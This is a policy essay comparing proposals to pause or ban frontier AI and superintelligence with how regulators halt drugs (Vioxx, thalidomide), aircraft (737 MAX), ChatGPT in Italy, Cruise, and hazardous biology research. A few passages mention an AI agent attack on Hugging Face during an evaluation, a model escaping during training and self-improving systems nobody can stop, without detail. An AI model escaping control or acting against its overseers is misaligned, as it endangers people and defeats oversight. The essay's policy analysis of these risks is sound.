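But Kapoor and Narayanan admit the adjustment could be painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and today's schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They concede that limiting access to advanced AI may help in the short run, and they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. This would justify a short delay in releasing a model that is unusually good at hacking, but not a general halt on training.

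They also say that the US government has done little to build resilience. They oppose extraordinary measures, but say that officials may be forced into them without resilience. Their case against halts therefore depends partly on a policy that governments have hardly begun to carry out. A legislator who expects this neglect to continue has more reason to consider a halt than one who expects governments to invest in resilience.

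### Product safety without premarket approval

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended a product safety approach in 2023, but in 2025 they wrote that rules that apply before deployment are "poorly suited to AI". Yet many product safety laws apply before sale, such as those requiring premarket approval of medicines.

Narayanan and Kapoor can largely reconcile the two positions by distinguishing a model from its uses. A hospital tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has one purpose, and a regulator can check whether it finds the right patients. A general-purpose model may write poems, computer code and legal letters, and its developer can't foresee every use. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to concentrate on uses. They write favourably about aviation safety rules and about the regulators who could revoke the licences of self-driving car companies. One company, Cruise,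 lost its licence and fell behind its rival Waymo. They therefore don't object to stopping a particular product that has proved unsafe.

Narayanan and Kapoor list approval of every new model among the demands to which extraordinary regulation might lead. Rather than treat AI models like drugs, they prefer to let developers release most models, require developers to be open about how their models work, watch for harm and respond quickly.

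"AI as Normal Technology" argues for avoiding rules before deployment because risks are hard to identify in advance. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate when the health software company Epic tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

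Supporters of premarket approval could draw the opposite lesson, that an independent regulator should have tested the tool before any hospital used it. Under a clinical hold, ignorance counts against the developer, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think ignorance about AI is a reason to release it and learn from experience. The better approach depends on how much harm a failure would do. A hospital can stop using a bad sepsis tool, although some patients may already have died because of it. But learning from experience would be a very poor method if a failure could kill millions of people before anyone noticed.

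### Thompson's objection

Derek Thompson admires the normal-technology view and accepts much of its account of the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he notes that American unemployment was still below 5 per cent three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, and that employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he asks what would happen if the view were wrong.

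He is mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement. He says that cars changed the world, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He also worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because new models can have abilities that even their developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan quote him as saying that treating AI as "abnormal" would compel governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

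Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside the model. An AI system that rewrote its own code might become much better at designing drugs, for example, but doctors would still have to wait months to see whether patients recovered. This is a good reply to predictions of sudden economic change. It applies less to misuse because, as they acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their defence against attackers is resilience, which may not improve as quickly as the models do.

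Thompson's conclusion can hold even if AI is a normal technology. If an AI model helps people make a biological weapon, a government can ban its sale as it would ban asbestos, whether or not AI will ever improve itself. Self-improvement matters more to the case for halting training, because a system that improved itself might become dangerous before its developer tried to sell it.

### Critics who say that AI is not normal

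*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a longer critique published online in 2026, argues that electricity is a poor comparison because earlier technologies helped people think and act, while AI can increasingly do the thinking. AI might take decades to spread through the economy and still change human life more than any earlier invention. This is a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it doesn't show that people will be unable to control AI.

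The critic also disputes the asteroid comparison, arguing that the danger from AI is more like that of nuclear war because it depends on billions of future decisions about how to use AI, on what attackers do and on how complex systems behave. This seems partly right. Researchers might discover whether a certain way of training gives models hidden goals, as astronomers discovered the asteroid's path. But they could not find out whether some army will later put such a model in charge of weapons.

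This correction makes it harder to dismiss the risk as something research will soon settle. It is also awkward for supporters of a pause, because if much of the uncertainty depends on future decisions, researchers could not remove it in six months or even ten years.

The critic next argues that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves priority, because we should multiply the probability by the size of the harm. But if the harm is large enough, this method can justify almost any measure, however unlikely the danger. The calculation must also include disasters that a halt might cause, such as a war over enforcement. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can do this calculation precisely. Still, a government has to choose between halting development and letting it continue, even without reliable numbers.

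The critic regards biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, because the risk requires only an AI that helps someone make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a terrorist would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get. This is reasonable as long as those obstacles remain, but AI might also help people overcome some of them.

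Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions may soon prove wrong. They expected AI not to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On forecasting, a critic cites the Forecasting Research Institute, whose trend line has AI matching the best human forecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, the critic cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most debates. The study is weaker evidence, because changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests.

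The critic still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies of resilience and decentralisation might survive these objections, and warns against slowing defensive technology while adversaries improve their weapons. So a person can reject the normal-technology view entirely and still oppose a general halt.

### When policymakers should change course

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor advised policymakers to pursue open models and competition cautiously, and to improve their "readiness to change course" if AI developed differently than the pair expected. They say it would matter, for example, if people adopted AI for high-stakes tasks too quickly for regulators to keep up, or if AI began to help attackers more than defenders. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong about nearly everything, because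 the parts of their view depend on one another.

To spot such changes early, they plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that would warn when agents had become capable enough to transform a particular field. They have not said what result would lead them to support a halt.

Their confidence has fallen somewhat. In September 2025 they wrote that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that known methods would have prevented it, but that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem". They are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability if companies and governments invest enough. They also want standards for how AI companies run themselves, which they call a key way to "pace the frontier". These standards would apply to developers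 before any release, so they go further than the product safety rules of 2023.

Whether AI can improve itself remains in dispute. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, Common Dreams reported.

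If Wang is right, the warning sign that Narayanan and Kapoor take most seriously could appear soon, and governments might have little time to respond. Passing a law, hiring inspectors and learning to check what a data centre is doing could take years. A government that accepts the normal-technology view could therefore reject a halt today and still start building the means to impose one later.

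## How regulators stop drugs, aircraft and vehicles

Regulators already halt many products without asking whether they could replace humanity. US drug law is the most useful comparison because regulators can stop a drug during testing, before it is sold, or after patients have started taking it. Aviation authorities ground aircraft under similar powers. In 2023, regulators in Italy and California also stopped two AI products under existing rules.

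### Three points at which US law can stop a drug

Under *Title 21* of the U.S. Code, nobody may ship a new drug between states without approval. Trials run under an exemption from this rule. The sponsor sends the FDA its animal test results, the trial design and details of how it makes the drug, and may start the trial 30 days later unless the agency objects.

The FDA can order a clinical hold during those 30 days or at any time afterwards. The director of the division that reviews the drug usually makes the decision. Grounds for a hold include an unreasonable risk of illness or injury and a lack of the information needed to assess the risk. As an example, the FDA describes a trial in which every volunteer would take a drug on the same day, even though the drug might cause a sudden reaction. If the volunteers took it one after another, doctors could stop after the first bad reaction.

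During a hold, no new volunteers may receive the drug, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking it. The FDA must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency has 30 days to decide whether the trial can go ahead. The hold has no fixed length, so the trial cannot resume if the sponsor never answers.

A company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new drug. It must submit full reports of its studies, and the FDA must refuse approval if they show the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show it is safe, or if the agency doesn't have enough information to tell. The company also needs "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which means well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA weighs benefits against risks, so it might approve a cancer drug that damages the nerves but refuse a sleeping pill that does the same. The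 company can appeal a refusal in federal court or apply again with better evidence.

After approval, the FDA has to justify a halt with new evidence and must first offer the company a hearing. Under the U.S. Code, the evidence only has to mean that the drug is no longer "shown to be safe", so the FDA does not have to prove that it causes harm. In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. The Secretary used this power in 1977 to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug, and the suspension led to the court case *Forsham v. Califano*.

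Companies often agree to withdraw a drug. eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application* lets the FDA ask a company to give up its hearing and voluntarily remove the drug from the market. The agency then publishes a summary of both sides' views. If the facts later change, the statute requires the Secretary to restore the approval.

### Rofecoxib: a risk that appeared after 18 months

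Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in the United States in 1999. It was meant to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. Trial results in March 2000 confirmed this, but more patients had heart attacks and other cardiovascular problems on Vioxx than on naproxen, an older drug. Researchers could not tell whether Vioxx damaged the heart or naproxen protected it. Vioxx stayed on the market, and its label did not mention the cardiovascular finding until April 2002.

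A later trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, which removed that doubt. Researchers wanted to know whether three years of treatment would prevent growths in the bowel, and they monitored heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots as a matter of safety. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported these results:

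| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Total years of follow-up | 3,059 | 3,327 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The risk with rofecoxib was 1.92 times the risk with the placebo (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), or about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. The two groups had similar rates during the first 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed the difference. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they analysed the results afterwards, so the 18-month figure is less certain than the overall increase.

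The trial had no formal rule for when to stop. An outside safety board reviewed the results as they came in and alerted Merck on 23 September 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. A week later Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. The drug had earned it $2.5 billion the year before. Merck (2004) believed it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new warning, but withdrew it because patients had other treatments and the data raised questions.

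Merck had withdrawn Vioxx voluntarily, so no order set conditions for its return. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug could go back on sale (Pharmafile, *FDA panel clears Vioxx return to market*, 2005). FDA officials recommended a further review before any return, and Merck never brought the drug back.

The same officials had to decide what to do about similar drugs. Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, concluded that the whole family of painkillers, including older drugs such as ibuprofen, probably raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They recommended stronger warnings for all of them but withdrawal of only one more drug, Pfizer's Bextra, because it could also cause life-threatening skin reactions and nobody had shown that it was better than the alternatives.

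The withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib) prevented further harm but came too late for many patients. *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease* (Mayor, 2005) reported an estimate that the drug could have caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The researchers studied patients of one health care organisation in California, so the national figure is an extrapolation, but even a much lower number would be a lot of harm to accept as a way of learning a drug's risks.

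### Thalidomide: a delay based on doubt

The German company Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sedative without side effects, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Grünenthal's American partner applied to the FDA in September 1960, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Under the law at the time, an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected within a short period. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the period each time.

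Kelsey thought the evidence for thalidomide's safety was poor, but she did not know that the drug caused birth defects. After British doctors reported nerve damage in patients, she asked for proof that it would not harm a fetus. She never had to formally refuse the application, because the company withdrew it in March 1962, a few months after Grünenthal had taken the drug off the market in Germany.

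By then thalidomide had been on sale in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The O'Neill Institute says it harmed at least 10,000 children worldwide. WETA reports more than 2,500 cases in Germany and 17 in the United States. American women could still get the drug because the company had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for loosely supervised trials. Later in 1962 Congress tightened the rules on trials and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

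Thalidomide is the best-known argument for halting a product because of doubts about its safety, but it shows that approach at its best. A regulator who delays a good drug also causes harm, and the patients who die waiting for it are much harder to identify than the children thalidomide injured.

The FDA eventually approved thalidomide, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug is still just as dangerous in pregnancy. Its label, as given in NDClist's *Thalomid Capsule*, warns that a single capsule can cause severe birth defects, so patients and prescribers must join a restricted distribution programme. FEP Blue's *Thalomid* (2026), an insurance policy, requires a woman who could become pregnant to have two negative pregnancy tests before she starts. Her doctor must also advise her to abstain from sex with men or use two forms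 of contraception from four weeks before treatment until four weeks after it. A permanent ban in 1962 would have denied the drug to patients it now helps.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before US airlines can fly it. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

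The FAA told pilots how to respond to such a failure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an internal analysis, the agency estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019, before the new software was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

China, acting on suspicion, grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union did so a day later. The FAA at first said it had no basis for grounding the planes. It grounded them on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes were alike and might have a common cause.

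Boeing kept building the aircraft for ten months after the grounding stopped flights. It had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage when it announced a suspension of production in December 2019.

The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020 and published the changes it required. The new software had to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, act only once in response to each false alarm, and let the pilots overpower it. Airlines had to move some wiring, train pilots in a simulator and test each aircraft in flight before it carried passengers again. The European regulator did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021.

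In this case, investigators had a good idea of the cause within weeks of the first crash, and the authorities could have prevented the second by grounding the aircraft. The ability to correct a mistake is worth much less if the people in charge wait too long to use it, as they did here, even in an industry often held up as one that learns from its accidents.

### ChatGPT in Italy and Cruise in California

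On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the pause letter, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority acted after a leak exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had given people too little information, had no clear legal basis for training on their data, and did not check users' ages.

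OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, but continued to sell the service elsewhere and to develop new models. In April the authority listed its conditions. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, have a valid legal basis for doing so, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users' ages. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April and had several more months to introduce a better age check.

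The Cruise case began with an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. The department considered the cars unsafe for public roads and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise could still test its cars with a human behind the wheel, and its rival Waymo could continue to run driverless taxis.

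The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department that its cars were safe to get its permits back. The company recalled 950 cars to change their software, but its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service in California.

The permits gave California more power over Cruise than regulators have over ordinary cars. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government has to find a defect or a breach of those standards before it can order a recall.

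Each regulator held a company responsible for what its system did, which is the product premise. Neither had to decide whether AI was a mind, a species or a tool. Both acted against AI products already in public use, so these cases don't show whether a regulator could stop an unreleased model.

### The five questions applied to products and AI

The five questions give the following comparison of the product halts with the AI proposals.

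| Halt | What it stops | Trigger | What someone must show | How it ends | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Giving a drug to people in a trial | Risk or missing information | The sponsor must correct each deficiency | The FDA accepts the response | FDA |
| Drug approval | Sale of any new drug | None, because the rule covers every new drug | The maker must show that the drug is safe and works | The FDA approves the drug | FDA |
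| Drug withdrawal | Sale of one drug | New evidence | The FDA must show that safety is no longer established | Approval returns if the facts change | FDA |
| 737 MAX grounding | Flights of one aircraft type | Two similar crashes | Boeing and the airlines must make set changes | The regulator lifts its order | Each country's aviation authority |
| ChatGPT order | Use of personal data from Italy | A data leak and suspected breaches of privacy law | OpenAI must meet listed conditions | The authority lifts its order | Italy's data protection authority |
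| Cruise suspension | Driverless cars of one company | An accident and a disputed account of it | Cruise must show that its cars are safe | The department restores the permits | California's Department of Motor Vehicles |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | A forecast | Scientists must agree on safety and the public must support it | Governments lift the prohibition | Not specified |
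| Sanders and Casar's pause | Training and new releases above a compute threshold | Recent incidents and forecasts | The government must staff a department and write rules | The department is ready | The new department |
| Sanders and Casar's permanent ban | Superintelligence | A forecast | Nothing would be enough | Congress changes the law | The new department |
| MIRI agreement | Large training runs and some research | A forecast | Not specified in the articles | The members amend it by consensus | A coalition of countries |

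The *Statement on Superintelligence* and the drug approval rule both start from a prohibition. A new drug is illegal to sell before anyone has found anything wrong with it, so the absence of harm from superintelligence so far is not enough reason to dismiss a ban. The comparison supports Russell's claim that the statement's signatories are asking for something familiar, at least on safety. Car regulation starts from permission instead. Governments usually reserve default prohibition for products whose faults can kill and are hard for buyers to detect.

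Drug law also places the burden of proof on the maker, but gives the maker a way to meet it. Because trials are exempt from the prohibition, a company can give a drug to a few dozen volunteers, then several hundred, then thousands, and the FDA can intervene at each stage. The statement's signatories do not describe comparable stages for superintelligence. Closely supervised work on slightly stronger systems could provide them, but only if mistakes along the way were survivable, which Scher and colleagues doubt.

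A drug company can get a clinical hold lifted by answering the FDA's questions, but an AI developer could not end Sanders and Casar's pause even with excellent safety evidence, because the government has to finish its own work first. A fixed deadline for the new department would make the pause more like a clinical hold.

Drug regulators can also decide when experts disagree. The FDA's advisers on Vioxx split 17 to 15, and the agency still had to choose what to do. If the law had required scientific consensus before a painkiller could stay on sale, every drug in Vioxx's family might have disappeared, including ones that most doctors considered worth the risk. Someone who fears extinction may reasonably demand more agreement about frontier AI than regulators need for a painkiller.

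### Stopping development

All six product halts apply to sale or use. The FDA's powers over a new drug mostly begin when a company wants to ship it or give it to people, so a chemist can discover and study a dangerous molecule without causing a halt. Boeing could build aircraft that nobody was allowed to fly. By contrast, Sanders and Casar's pause and the MIRI agreement would stop companies from training a model even if they promised never to release it.

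When governments restrict the making of a product, it is usually because making it is dangerous or the product is easy to steal. An explosives factory needs a licence because it could blow up and kill people nearby. Supporters of a training halt therefore need to show that, in these respects, a frontier model is more like explosives than like a drug in a sealed bottle.

The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal evaluation gives supporters of a pause some evidence, but a rule like the clinical hold could stop such tests without stopping all training. The case for a wider halt would still depend on the other reasons in the 2023 pause letter, such as the risk that a model escapes during training.

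### Banning a whole class

Regulators in these cases chose narrow targets. The FAA grounded one type of aircraft and let airlines fly older 737s. California stopped Cruise but allowed Waymo to continue. Even when Jenkins and Seligman found evidence of a risk across a family of painkillers, they recommended warnings for the whole family but treated withdrawal as a separate decision for each drug.

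This is partly because a regulator can compare products that already exist. The FDA knew how often patients had heart attacks on each of several painkillers, so it could look for the ones with the worst balance of risks and benefits. Regulators can't compare superintelligences, because none exist. A default prohibition avoids this problem by covering the whole class and letting each maker apply for an exception. That would fit an approval system for frontier models, but it doesn't support a permanent ban on all superintelligence, because no maker could apply for an exception under such a ban.

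Some bans, such as those on asbestos, permanently cover a whole class of product. But governments banned asbestos after decades of deaths, when they knew that its fibres caused disease and that builders could use other materials. Superintelligence has no similar record, so Sanders and Casar need another reason to think that no version could ever be acceptable, such as the argument that a single failure would be irreparable.

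### Consent and borders

Elected politicians write the laws, but experts apply them to each drug or aircraft. No regulator in these cases asked the public to approve a product, and the FDA can approve or refuse a drug regardless of its popularity.

Drug trials do require a different kind of consent. Under the U.S. Code, researchers must normally tell volunteers that a drug is experimental and get their agreement. FDA approval does not replace that agreement, because the volunteers bear the risk. The institute could similarly argue that everyone should have a say in superintelligence if developers are running an experiment on everyone.

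A volunteer can refuse to join a drug trial without stopping it for other people, but consent to superintelligence would have to be collective, with some people overruling others. Drug law offers no model for that kind of decision, though a legislature or a referendum can make it.

Product regulators can also usually protect people in their own country without other governments' help, which AI regulators may not be able to do. Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies while German ones went on selling it, and far fewer American children were harmed. A national halt can work the same way when an AI model gives bad advice or breaches privacy, and Italy could block ChatGPT on its own. But if the danger is a cyberattack, an engineered virus or a system that nobody can stop, a model trained abroad could harm people in a country that had refused to allow it.

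### What product law could supply

Legislators could write a strict AI law almost entirely from existing product rules. Developers would need clearance before any test in which a frontier model could act on outside computers, and approval before release. Not knowing a model's risks would count against them. An inspector could stop a test by telephone, as the FDA can, but would then have to give written reasons and answer the developer's response within 30 days. After release, a minister could immediately suspend a model that posed an imminent danger, although this would help only with copies the developer could still reach.

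Such a law would cover the approval rules in Sanders and Casar's bill and much of what the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* want on safety. It could keep superintelligence illegal for decades if nobody showed that it was safe. Its supporters would not have to believe that AI could succeed humanity.

The law would have to let a developer win approval, however, because a regulator who will never accept any evidence is no longer judging safety. It would also have to consider benefits, as the FDA did when it approved thalidomide for cancer patients. A legislature could still prohibit all training above a certain size, make a ban permanent or require a public vote, but it would need reasons that drug and aircraft regulators do not normally give. Other countries would also have to agree if the danger crossed borders.

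## Moratoria on hazardous research

Drug regulators mostly leave laboratory research alone, but biologists have less freedom to work with organisms that might escape and multiply. Since 1974, biologists and the governments that fund them have halted several kinds of experiment before there was a product to sell. They feared organisms that could spread beyond anyone's control, but nobody thought of these organisms as successors to humanity.

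### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They did this with genes from frogs and fruit flies. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, led a committee on the subject.

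The committee's eleven members published their recommendations in the journal *Science* on 26 July 1974. In the letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
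- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The committee asked only for careful thought before experiments with other animal DNA. The moratorium would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

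No law backed the request. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed the moratorium. It helped that two members of the committee, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had developed the technique and were restricting their own work.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether the moratorium should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

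| Level | Typical experiments | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, if the result seems harmless | Access for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
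| High | Work that could produce a severe disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste, bacteria that tests show cannot grow elsewhere |

The organisers expected the main safeguard against a disastrous escape to be weakened bacteria, which biologists would genetically alter so that they could hardly multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

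The scientists at Asilomar ended the moratorium after seven months, although they had no proof that the work was safe. They still did not know, for example, whether recombinant DNA would help bacteria survive outdoors. But they thought containment would let them find out at an acceptable risk, so they set strict rules at first and planned to revise them as they learned. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded, and it later relaxed them when the feared harm did not appear.

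The Asilomar levels, like the stages of a drug trial, provide a way to move from prohibition to supervised work, but moving is safe only if the containment holds while researchers are still learning.

### The funding pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. For example, a virologist might alter a bird flu virus to find out which mutations would let it spread between mammals. Supporters hope this will help them recognise a dangerous strain before it appears in nature. Critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch fear that a laboratory worker will catch an altered virus without noticing and start a pandemic.

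In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at US government laboratories made officials reconsider the risk. On 17 October, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or spread more easily between them through the air. It said it chose these viruses because they could cause pandemics. Researchers could still study natural strains, isolated genes and computer models.

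The pause applied differently to work already under way. The government stopped experiments it had commissioned under contract, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. It also encouraged privately funded scientists to do the same. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

The NIH first identified 18 projects that might be covered, then discussed with each scientist whether the definition applied. The pause eventually affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Because there were so few projects, officials could judge each one by what it was likely to produce.

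The government planned to write a new policy and end the pause in less than a year, but this took more than three. The NIH resumed funding on 19 December 2017 (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could also overrun, and it would stop far more activity.

Under the new procedure, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed proposals before they could receive money. The researchers had to show that:

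- the work was scientifically sound
- the virus they wanted to create was a credible source of a future pandemic
- the possible benefits justified the risks
- no safer method would work equally well.

Lipsitch called the procedure "a small step forward" but thought the last condition left a loophole, because only dangerous experiments can answer some questions. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said the new policy merely regularised what the agency had already been doing through exemptions.

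The government has since become much stricter. In 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for it altogether and replaces the earlier reviews. An independent body will check that borderline projects do not fall under the prohibition. The government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work.

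The wider definition has caused problems. Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), a Chinese article, reports that about half of the 40 projects agencies suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the United States less prepared for outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that halts on AI can weaken a society's defences.

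### Mirror bacteria

The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. In every known organism, DNA is built from right-handed units and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can build one yet, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) estimated that doing so would take at least another decade. Its 38 authors, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, concluded that nobody should create them.

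Their main worry is that a mirror bacterium might evade immune systems, which recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. If it entered the body through a small cut, it might multiply unchecked. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It could live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

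They found the kind of containment that had satisfied the scientists at Asilomar inadequate. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but the bacterium might evolve to do without it, or someone might deliberately remove the safeguard. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients and crops, but nobody could distribute them through every forest and ocean.

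This argument has much the same structure as the case for banning superintelligence, but a mirror bacterium has no goals and could not outwit anyone. It would be dangerous because it would multiply and little could stop it.

Adamala and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror life. They would prohibit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and the production of a complete mirror genome or full set of mirror proteins. They would allow work on individual mirror molecules, because these cannot reproduce and may make good medicines. This work could also help settle whether the danger is real, since scientists can test how immune cells respond to mirror proteins without building a bacterium. Tests on weaker AI systems may reveal less about superintelligence than these tests reveal about mirror bacteria.

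Scientists appear to have voluntarily stopped trying to create mirror bacteria. Two of the 38 authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all such research had ended. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after another meeting at Asilomar that February. The 2026 US policy denies federal money to anyone who wants to create mirror organisms, but Huxiu reported in September that no government had passed a law against such research and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

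Researchers gave up little by halting work on mirror life, because success was years away and chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways. The halt is therefore good evidence that scientists will take an irreversible danger seriously, but weak evidence that they would give up something valuable to avoid it.

### Cloning and heritable genome editing

Some objections to human cloning are about safety. Dolly the sheep, whose birth Scottish researchers announced in 1997, was the only lamb from 277 attempts. That year a US advisory commission concluded that nobody could yet clone a child safely. It recommended a ban that Congress would have to review after three to five years, but Congress never passed one.

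In 1998 the Council of Europe adopted a protocol prohibiting human cloning on the ground that deliberately creating genetically identical people violates human dignity. This objection would remain even if better results in sheep weakened the US commission's argument about safety.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, raises both kinds of objection. An edit might damage the wrong gene, and people also fear that parents would come to treat children as products to design or that rich families would buy lasting genetic advantages. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

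In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on creating genetically edited children. They suggested an initial period of perhaps five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it consulted other countries, found the use justified and had broad agreement in its own society. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also calls for both evidence of safety and public support.

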